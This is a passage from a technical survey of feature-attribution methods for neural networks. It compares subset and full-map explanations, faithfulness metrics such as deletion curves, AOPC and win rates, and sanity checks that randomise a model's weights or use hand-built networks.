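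Axiotis and colleagues conclude that attribution should be treated as subset selection from the start. Let G(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. They define the quality of a ranking at length k as G for its first k features divided by the highest G for any k features. In the example, the top two features have a quality of 9/11, or about 0.82. A ranking's overall quality is the area under the curve of G against k.

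Their method, *Greedy PIG*, improves the ranking by running Integrated Gradients repeatedly:

1. Compute the scores from the current baseline.
2. Select the feature or features with the highest scores.
3. Give the selected features their real values in the baseline, so that they no longer change along the path.
4. Repeat with the remaining features.

Once the method has selected one copy, the maximum can no longer rise, so the other copies score zero and the fourth feature comes next. Applied to the film review with the formula above, the method selects "good" in the first round. With "good" in the baseline, "very" scores 0.25 and "nice" only 0.05, so the second round selects "very", which completes the minimal subset. But the method never reverses a selection, so if "nice" had scored highest in the first round, it would have stayed in the list.

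On 1,466 photographs, Axiotis and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked pixels and measured the probability of the predicted class, averaged over every number of pixels kept. Greedy PIG reached 0.85, compared with 0.26 for Integrated Gradients and 0.44 for a smoothed version. The computation was similar, since Greedy PIG used 100 rounds of 20 steps and Integrated Gradients used 2,000 steps. The test measures the same quantity that Greedy PIG maximises, so the result confirms that the method works as designed. Greedy PIG could score well by finding pixels that make the network more confident than the whole photograph does. A second test makes this less likely because it compares the probabilities of all classes with those for the complete image. Greedy PIG also did best on that test, scoring 0.67 against 2.08 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better).

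The researchers state that their definition does not suit someone who wants scores for all the features. Copies of a feature should then get equal scores, as they already do with Integrated Gradients. Under the researchers' definition, the second copy gets a zero because it is not needed once the first is there, but a reader could easily take the zero to mean that the feature is irrelevant.

A subset search can still cover every feature if it continues until none are left. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define attribution as the ordering of image regions whose successive subsets score best on average, and they approximate this ordering by greedy search. A subset scores well if keeping it preserves the prediction and removing it lowers the model's confidence. The search ranks every region, but the ranks don't show whether a region counted for or against the prediction.

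### Arguments for subsets and for full maps

Brevity is the obvious argument for a subset. *DD-CAM* lists less mental effort and less cluttered images among the benefits, and adds that every selected unit is provably necessary. But a unit that is necessary within the subset may not be necessary in the full input. In the subset {"tastes", "good"}, "good" is necessary, but in the full review it is not, because "refreshing" would take its place. Readers of a short list can easily conclude that the decision depended on these features alone.

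Readers can also check a subset without trusting the method that found it. Checking baseline sufficiency takes only one run of the model. The check can also reveal that a model relies on unexpected parts of its input. When Carter and colleagues gave their network only the sentences that people had marked as relevant to a beer's aroma, these often did not preserve its prediction, so the network was relying on other parts of the text.

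The guarantee is only as good as the replacement for the missing features. *MiSS* limits its guarantee to the given input, division into features, kind of perturbation and threshold. Bassan and colleagues showed how much this matters by checking the same subsets in three ways in tests on handwritten digits. The table shows how often the subsets were sufficient.

| Method | Robust | Probabilistic | Baseline of zeros |
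|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Anchors | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |

The robust test changed each of the other pixels by at most 0.12, so much of the digit was probably still visible, whereas setting those pixels to zero removed the parts of the digit they contained. A claim that 2 per cent of the pixels "suffice" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the other 98 per cent were treated.

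The main argument for a full map is that it includes evidence against the prediction. A doctor who sees only the findings in favour of a diagnosis cannot judge how close the decision was. Defenders of subsets can reply that a second list can supply the missing evidence. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes *contrastive* explanations, which are sets of features that could alter the prediction if changed. In the loan example, these are again the three pairs, so the applicant would have to change two of the three facts. This list is more useful to the applicant than a map, but it still does not identify features that counted in the applicant's favour.

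Maps are also better than subsets at representing weak influences spread over many features. Suppose 100 features each add 0.05 to a logit, and the threshold is 3. Any 60 of them are enough to reach it, so there are about 10²⁸ minimal subsets, and reporting one of them would be arbitrary. A map with 100 equal scores describes the model correctly. But a real map of many small scores looks much like noise, and a reader has no simple way to tell the two apart. A partial remedy is to add up the scores by region or passage, then remove the whole group and check whether the output changes as predicted.

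Finally, a map needs no cut-off. It still shows features that a subset would narrowly exclude, and readers can choose their own threshold. In practice, the colour scale often sets a threshold implicitly, whereas a subset makes the cut-off explicit.

### Choosing one form or reporting both

The following procedure starts with a map, because a map takes little computation, and adds a subset where it helps.

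1. Decide on the question. "What is enough for this decision?" calls for a subset. "What counted for and against it, and how much?" calls for a full map. "What would have to change?" calls for a contrastive set.
2. Compute a full map with a contribution method such as Integrated Gradients, and keep the signs.
3. Add features in order of their scores until they alone preserve the prediction. Run the model each time, since the sum of the scores is not a reliable guide. If the list becomes long, try Greedy PIG or backward elimination.
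4. Drop each selected feature in turn, and leave it out if the prediction survives without it. For a list of five features, one round takes five runs.
5. Repeat the sufficiency check with a second kind of replacement, such as random values instead of a mask token. If the result changes, report both results.
6. Look for alternatives. Mask the whole subset and see whether the prediction survives. Then mask one selected feature at a time and search again, which also finds subsets that overlap with the first, such as the other pairs in the loan example.
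7. Report the subset alone only if it is short, no alternative turned up and the map contains no strong negative scores. If there are alternatives or strong counter-evidence, report the map as well. If no short subset exists, report the map alone, with scores added up by region or passage.

If a learned selector chose the subset, steps 3 to 5 should use an evaluator trained on random masks instead of the selector's own predictor. For the review "nice, in fact, it was very good", the procedure first selects "good", "nice" and "very", because "good" and "nice" together are not enough. Step 4 then drops "nice". Masking "good" and "very" leaves a score of 0.7. The report would therefore give {"good", "very"} as the reason for the 0.9 score and use the map to show that "nice" alone would have kept the review clearly positive.

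## Testing scores by removing or keeping features

Researchers test full maps much as they test selected subsets. They remove or keep the highest-scored features, usually varying how many, and record how the model's output changes.

### Deletion, insertion and the area over the curve

A *deletion curve* takes three steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace them one at a time, in that order, with an uninformative value, and run the model after each replacement.
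3. Plot the output against the number of features removed, and compute the area under the curve. A small area is good, because the output should fall early if the top features matter.

An *insertion curve* starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a large area under the curve is good. The table gives the probability of "positive", in per cent, along both curves for "Slow start but a superb, moving film".

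| Words removed or restored so far | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 50.0 |
| superb | 64.6 | 92.4 |
| superb, moving | 31.0 | 98.0 |
| The same and the four neutral words | 31.0 | 98.0 |
| All seven, with "slow" last | 50.0 | 95.7 |
| Average over the seven steps | 38.5 | 96.9 |

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) explains that, for images, evaluators usually replace pixels with zeros in the deletion test and with a blurred version of the image in the insertion test. The paper uses "deletion curve" for a test that removes the least important features first, which is the insertion curve read backwards. Readers therefore need to check which order a paper uses.

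For text, the standard metrics come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of data sets in which people have marked the words that justify each label. If s is the probability of the predicted class, x the input and R a list of selected words, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For "superb" and "moving", comprehensiveness is 0.957 − 0.310 = 0.647. Sufficiency is 0.957 − 0.980 = −0.023, which is negative because removing "slow" raises the probability.

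To avoid depending on one list length, researchers average over many. The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, is the average drop in the output over all N steps of a removal:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when the highest-scored features are removed first, and sufficiency as the AOPC when the lowest-scored are removed first. For a single input, comprehensiveness is the original output minus the area under the deletion curve, or 0.957 − 0.385 = 0.572 for the film review. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve therefore always agree on which of two maps is better, provided both tests remove features in the same way.

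A ranking can have the best area without giving the best list of features at every length. In the rule-based model that scores "nice, in fact, it was very good", the best single word is "nice", with 0.7, but the best pair is "very" and "good", with 0.9. No ranking can start with "nice" and also have "very" and "good" as its first two words. The order "good", "very", "nice" has the largest insertion area, although its first word reaches only 0.6. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking gives the best list at every length if each best list contains the next shorter one, which is not the case here. These curves are less suited to explanations that only select a subset, because such explanations don't rank the remaining features.

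Møller and colleagues also train a second network to produce rankings with a large insertion area. At each training step, they keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels and compare the model's output with its output for the whole image. Their rankings did better on average than those of other methods in the insertion and deletion tests, but the training had optimised nearly the same quantity, so their good results on two other measures are more informative. Their analysis also shows how to estimate the area with less computation. If the output lies between 0 and 1, running the model at 1,000 random points on the curve gives the area to within 0.05 more than 98 per cent of the time, even for an image with 50,176 pixels.

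### What the order of the scores leaves out

Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC all depend only on how the features are ranked. A map that gave "superb" 2.5 and "moving" 2.49 would score the same as the correct one, so a good result supports the ranking but not the claim that "superb" contributed almost twice as much as "moving".

*Infidelity* also tests the sizes. The evaluator changes the input by subtracting a random perturbation I, and compares the change in output that the scores φ predict with the change that occurs:

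infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

For the linear model 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 at (2, 5), the gradient (3, −2) correctly predicts that lowering x₁ from 2 to 0 will lower the output by 3 × 2 = 6, so the error is zero. Doubling both scores would leave the ranking unchanged but predict a drop of 12, for a squared error of 36. Zero error is not always possible. If the output is 1 when either of two features is present, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1, and no pair of scores can predict all three results.

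These metrics can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its output if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and 0.4 if it contains "funny". In a review with all three words, keeping only "superb" preserves 0.6 and keeping only "funny" preserves 0.4, so "superb" has better sufficiency. But removing "superb" changes nothing, because "moving" still adds the 0.6, while removing "funny" lowers the output by 0.4, so "funny" has better comprehensiveness.

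Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can give opposite verdicts. They argue that the usual definition of faithfulness leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think the use of the explanation has to justify these choices. American lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

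### Comparing different models

AOPC results look like marks out of 1, and Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare them across models. Two linear models show why such comparisons can mislead. Each has four features, all equal to 1, and outputs 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The correct scores are the terms of each sum. Removing the features of f₁ from the highest score down lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but f₂ gets the better result because it relies on fewer features. Even a wrong explanation of f₂ can do better than the correct one of f₁. Swapping the top two features in the ranking for f₂ gives drops of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.775.

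Interactions between features have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues tried every removal order for two more models. The first adds 0.7 to its output if either feature in one pair is present, and 0.3 if either feature in a second pair is present. The second model adds these amounts only if both features in the pair are present.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
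| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either feature of each pair | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both features of each pair | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the last model gets a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible one for the model above it.

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to rescale each result by the model's attainable range for that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

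(The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest.) The correct explanations of f₁ and f₂ now both get 1, and the wrong explanation of f₂ falls to 0.77.

The ranges of real language models differ just as much. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between ordinary and normalised results on five data sets. It was 0.81 to 0.99 when they compared attribution methods on the same model, but 0.25 to 1 when they compared models. Normalising therefore matters mainly for claims that one model is easier to explain than another.

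Finding the limits means searching through the possible orders of the features. N features have N! orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues keep only the most promising partial orders at each step. When they kept five, the search with BERT took about a minute for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. Models trained on news topics needed 1,000 partial orders for stable results, possibly because some words in news texts have an effect only in combination.

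A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 means that no other order of removing features makes the output fall faster. The score is no more reliable as evidence than the removals used to compute it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Like a black baseline, a photograph with half its pixels blacked out differs from the training data, so the model's output may fall because the input is unusual, not because the missing pixels contained the evidence. This effect may differ between maps, because removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves speckles if they are scattered and one large hole if the map is smooth.

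Madsen and colleagues address the objection in their definition of faithfulness. They count scores as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a given kind of change to the input and the model has trained on inputs changed in that way. Steerling-8B meets the second condition for masked tokens. Most models do not meet it for any kind of removal, so the definition, taken strictly, rules out removal tests for most models in use.

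#### Retraining the model

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", an early way to address the problem that altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. The evaluator removes a chosen share of pixels, starting with the highest-scored, from every image in the data set, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained information it needed. The original study trained five networks for each combination of attribution method and share removed. In a test on artificial data with the useful features ranked last, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and removal reached the useful ones.

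Some gradient methods did poorly on small photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels selected by Integrated Gradients had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, but the researchers' own method matched it once they smoothed its maps. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a new network can often reconstruct scattered missing pixels but not a missing block. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

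Another problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret point out, is that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. The L2X selector encoded a digit in the position of one pixel, and a network trained on images with missing pixels can learn a similar code. Accuracy then stays high even though the map identified the right pixels.

ROAR's most basic problem is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as a measure of which features matter in the data set, rather than in one model. Suppose a cat classifier uses only the ears, although the whiskers would work just as well, and a correct map highlights the ears. ROAR removes the ears and trains a new network, which learns to use the whiskers and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct map as a failure.

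Later methods try to avoid retraining from scratch. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a method called ROAD fills in the missing pixels with estimates instead, after its developers found that the shape of the missing areas reveals the class. *F-Fidelity* fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs, which takes less computation than full retraining but still changes the model being tested.

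### Soft masking and the number of words kept

*Soft masking* removes features at random without changing the model, with probabilities that depend on the features' scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two such metrics that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023. Both require scores between 0 and 1. In the sufficiency metric, *Soft-NS*, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. In the comprehensiveness metric, *Soft-NC*, the same token gets the vector of zeros 90 per cent of the time. Both metrics therefore use the scores themselves, not just their ranking.

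The evaluator then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

where D_keep and D_remove are the distances for the two kinds of masked text. If D₀ is 0.8, D_keep 0.5 and D_remove 0.6, Soft-NS is 0.375 and Soft-NC is 0.75. Higher is better for both.

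This only partly answers the objection about strange inputs, because each sampled text still contains zero vectors, which the model did not see in training. Huang and Chan identify a different flaw. The average score determines how many words are kept, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text and gets a better Soft-NS for that reason alone. The table shows their results for IMDb film reviews with the language model Llama.

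| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |

Random scores did about 50 per cent better than the gradient methods on sufficiency, but they kept about four times as many words. Value Zeroing, which blanks each token in turn and records the effect, kept the fewest words and came last. Soft-NC did not favour random scores in the same way, although random scores also removed the most words.

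Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies each token's value vector in an attention layer by the gradient of the next token's logit and by an attention weight, then adds up the positive results over several layers. It calculates the attention weights with min-max scaling instead of softmax, and this spreads the scores over more words.

#### Keeping the same fraction for every method

The correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target fraction π. Every method then keeps the same number of words on average. Take three methods that score the same four words, with a target of 0.4:

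| Method | Original scores | Average | Power | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 |
| B | 0.81, 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 |
| C | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.54 | 0.46, 0.34, 0.46, 0.34 |

Under the original metric, C keeps 2.2 words on average, A keeps 1.6 and B keeps 1.1. After the correction, each keeps 1.6. A and B become identical, as they should, because they differed only in scale. C can now do well only by keeping the right words, which is unlikely because its scores are nearly equal. A score of exactly zero stays at zero whatever power it is raised to, so a map with many zeros cannot reach a high target.

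Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve. In the comprehensiveness version, π is the fraction removed. The table shows averages over five data sets. The figures for the two smaller models come from an earlier version of the paper and those for the largest model come from the revised version, so figures are comparable only within a column.

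| Scores | Llama 8B: sufficiency | Llama 8B: compreh. | Mistral 7B: sufficiency | Mistral 7B: compreh. | Llama 70B: sufficiency | Llama 70B: compreh. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
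| Attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 | 0.593 | 0.420 |

In the earlier results, random scores did not come last even when the number of words was matched. With Llama, they came second to Grad-ELLM on both metrics, and with Mistral they came first on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral depends more evenly on many words, so random removal does more damage. Llama's average comprehensiveness depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which Grad-ELLM scored 2.46 and random scores 2.38. Values above 1 mean that removing part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would rise from second-last to first on this average.

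The revised paper concludes that Grad-ELLM is strong on comprehensiveness and that no method dominates on sufficiency. The results for the largest model are consistent with this, and random scores clearly do worst on sufficiency for that model. The advantage over random scores appears mostly when more than half of the text is kept. When less is kept, the text may be too damaged for even the right words to preserve the prediction.

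The shape of the curve also shows what kind of evidence a method finds. High sufficiency when only a small fraction of the words is kept means the method has found *compact* evidence, a few words that nearly reproduce the prediction. High comprehensiveness across all fractions means it has found *broad* evidence, including words that could stand in for one another. On the largest model, attention scores were best on average at finding words that preserved the prediction, while Grad-ELLM was slightly better at finding words whose removal changed it.

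Grad-ELLM's lead should be discounted somewhat, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines for each data set and model using its results on these same metrics. They also ran a version of the test that kept the attention weights from the original text fixed, so that masking a word could not redirect attention. In that version, random scores came last on sufficiency for both smaller models, at 0.48. The gradient methods in the table scored 0.57 to 0.58 with Llama and 0.54 to 0.55 with Mistral, close to or ahead of Grad-ELLM's 0.57 and 0.53.

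Tests that use only the ranking avoid unequal word counts, because every method removes the same number of tokens at each step. When Huang and Chan restored words in order of importance, the predicted label differed from the original an average of 21 to 22 per cent of the time with random scores, 17 per cent with Grad-ELLM and 14 to 15 per cent with the gradient methods. Word counts still need matching when explanations differ in form, for example when some score single words and others score pairs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore changes the same number of distinct tokens for every method and includes a random baseline of the same size.

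### Comparing explanations with random ones

A comprehensiveness of 0.9 sounds impressive, but removing any fifth of the words might have had the same effect. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make the comparison with random words the centre of the test. They take the top 20 per cent of tokens, alter the rest, and calculate what share of the prediction survives:

share retained = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input))

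They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance has a win rate of about 50 per cent.

The method of removal, or *operator*, also varies. *Deletion* cuts the other tokens out of the text. *Retrieval infill* keeps the text's length by replacing them with tokens from other examples, leaving out words that suggest a label. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty input 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive".

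| Operator | Remaining text | Probability | Share retained | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | gorgeous seductive | 0.72 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Retrieval infill | gorgeous a seductive an | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68% |

Even a win rate of 92 per cent on one sentence is modest evidence, because four of the 50 random sets did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. Basu and Chakraborty therefore used up to 500 examples per data set. They tested attention scores and gradient scores for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on two sentiment tasks, a topic task and a task that involves judging whether one sentence implies another.

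Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had a win rate below 50 per cent, and 14 of the 18 used gradient scores. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", which is too strong for many of them. Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45 and 50 per cent, close to chance, and only two were below 40. But in one of the clear individual failures, a model's gradient scores for "gorgeous, witty, seductive" selected the word "a" and lost to every random set under both operators.

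The choice of operator sometimes determined whether a win rate counted as positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty set the threshold at 55 per cent, and switching between deletion and infill moved five of the 28 combinations that used attention across it. On the sentence-pair task, attention scores for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 per cent under deletion but 42.6 per cent under infill. Gradient scores for the same model and task had nearly the same win rate under both, at 83.7 per cent for deletion and 83.4 per cent for infill. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very unnatural text.

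In a small test with GPT-2, attention scores had a win rate of 59.8 per cent under deletion but only about 13 per cent under masking, where a special token replaced the other words. Basu and Chakraborty excluded masking for models of this kind because it produces degenerate outputs. Soft masking may have a similar weakness, since it also replaces a word's vector with an unfamiliar one.

The win rate also depends on the length of the list and the wording of the prompt. On German reviews, the win rate of GPT-2's attention scores rose from 47 to 67 per cent as the list grew from 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens. On English reviews, rewording the prompt lowered it from 73 to 43 per cent. But with those two prompts GPT-2 classified only 52 and 59 per cent of the reviews correctly, so there was little sound reasoning for the scores to explain.

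Basu and Chakraborty also applied the random comparison to written reasoning, removing whole steps instead of tokens. They compared it with ERASER's raw metrics in 120 combinations of model, task and metric. The two methods gave different verdicts in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the raw result looked good although the explanation did not do clearly better than random steps. For one model on a set of common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19 per cent. Removing almost any part of the reasoning disrupted the answer, so the high raw score was little evidence that the chosen steps were especially important.

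In tests with three models on one task, win rates had no detectable correlation with human markings of the relevant words. This supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties, though the samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating any gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. Their strongest evidence for gradient scores comes from Llama 3.1 on the sentence-pair task, where the win rate was 97 per cent under deletion and 90 per cent under infill. Using the random sets multiplies the computation by about 50. They left out Integrated Gradients for models with 7 billion parameters or more because of memory limits, so it is unknown whether it would have beaten random words where the gradient scores did not.

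## Testing scores against known answers, and what theory rules out

Removal tests are hard to interpret because they depend on how a model responds to damaged inputs. Researchers can avoid this by altering the model instead of the input, or by creating a problem where they already know which features matter.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

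The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. *Guided backpropagation* is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, which makes its maps look sharp and attractive. It failed because its maps hardly changed on any network or data set, no matter how much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

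Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and their absolute scores ranked the pixels much as before. However, the rank correlation between the signed scores and the originals fell to about zero almost immediately.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose five pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. Random gradients of 2, −1, −3, 1 and 4 give scores of 0, 0, −2.7, 0.8 and 0. A second random set of −1, 3, 2, −2 and 1 gives 0, 0, 1.8, −1.6 and 0. The same two pixels stand out both times, with their signs reversed, even though the two sets of gradients are unrelated. A display of absolute values hides the signs, so it would mostly show the shape of the image.

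Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising them. The maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a handwritten digit clearly enough for an analyst to mistake the map for a legitimate explanation.

The test is still in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) cautions that the test's results can depend on how the random weights are drawn.

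#### When a correct map should not change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail the test because of the task rather than a flaw in the method. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, and even an untrained network responds to its strokes, so correct maps for the trained and untrained networks could both highlight the digit. Photographs with one object in the centre may have the same problem.

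They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network's map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, each image contains two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a certain group of classes determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test that combined digits with other shapes.

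Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on a suitable task. The evidence consists of example maps, with no measure of similarity over a whole test set, but it does weaken the case for rejecting guided backpropagation altogether. Guided backpropagation still calls for caution in practice, because on an ordinary photograph of one object its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

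### Problems with known answers

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. Researchers can check whether the scores are correct only if they know which features the model uses.

*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) tests attribution methods on generated tables in which a few columns determine the label and the rest are random decoys. In one table, the label depends on whether two numbers lie on the same side of 0.5, so neither number is informative without the other. The paper found that gradient methods were far from reliable at picking out the relevant columns when there were many decoys. But its largest tables had 2,048 columns and only 1,000 rows. A network trained on such data may rely on decoys by chance, and correct scores would then rank those decoys highly, so the benchmark tests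 the network and the attribution method together.

Any network trained on artificial data may also not use all the features it was meant to use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to affect the answer. It reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

#### Networks built by hand

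Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting every weight themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and picks the most common one, ignoring the background. Its basic part recognises a whole number. The function

g_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 for the others, so ReLU(g₄(x) − g₅(x)) is 1 only when x = 5. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Every coloured pixel has the same influence, and pixels of rival colours count against the chosen one, so the correct map is known down to its signs.

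Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the images' true background, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers considered only supporting evidence and blurred the correct map to allow for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. A failure in this test is stronger evidence than a pass, because a hand-built network without attention layers does not fully resemble the trained models that people use.

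Zhang and colleagues also used the same network to check removal tests. They added a mode in which unfamiliar colours cause unpredictable outputs, as unfamiliar inputs can in a trained network. They then ranked the attribution methods by their insertion and deletion curves and compared the results with the ranking based on the correct maps.

| Test | Rank correlation without the extra mode | Rank correlation with it |
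|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

With the extra mode, the insertion ranking contained almost no information about which methods were right. This is direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs can ruin a removal test, although the researchers chose how erratically the network would behave.

#### Planted shortcuts and regions that cannot matter

Planting a shortcut is a compromise between testing on a hand-built network and testing on an ordinary one. The researcher trains a real model on data containing an artificial clue, then checks that the model uses it, as Bastings and colleagues did with made-up tokens. But such a clue is usually strong and confined to one or two places, so a method that finds it may still score many weak features inaccurately.

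A test can also guarantee that part of an input has no influence on the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a grid. Earlier tests of this kind ran one network on the whole grid and assumed, for example, that only a dog in the top left corner affected the output for its breed, although a second dog elsewhere could affect it too. Rao and colleagues instead processed each photograph separately and gave each its own classifier. The other three photographs could not affect that classifier's output, so any nonzero score on them was wrong.

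In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly in the bottom right corner that could not have affected the output. This can happen because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all cells before multiplying it by the activations. Suppose a channel detects butterflies and has an activation of 4 in the top left and bottom right cells of a 2 by 2 grid, but the output depends only on the top left cell, with a slope of 1. The channel's average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both butterflies a score of 1. Multiplying each cell's activation by its own gradient would give the top left butterfly a score of 4 and the bottom right one a score of 0.

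Rao and colleagues also point out that Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. When they applied the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared.

### Thirteen methods on eight image models

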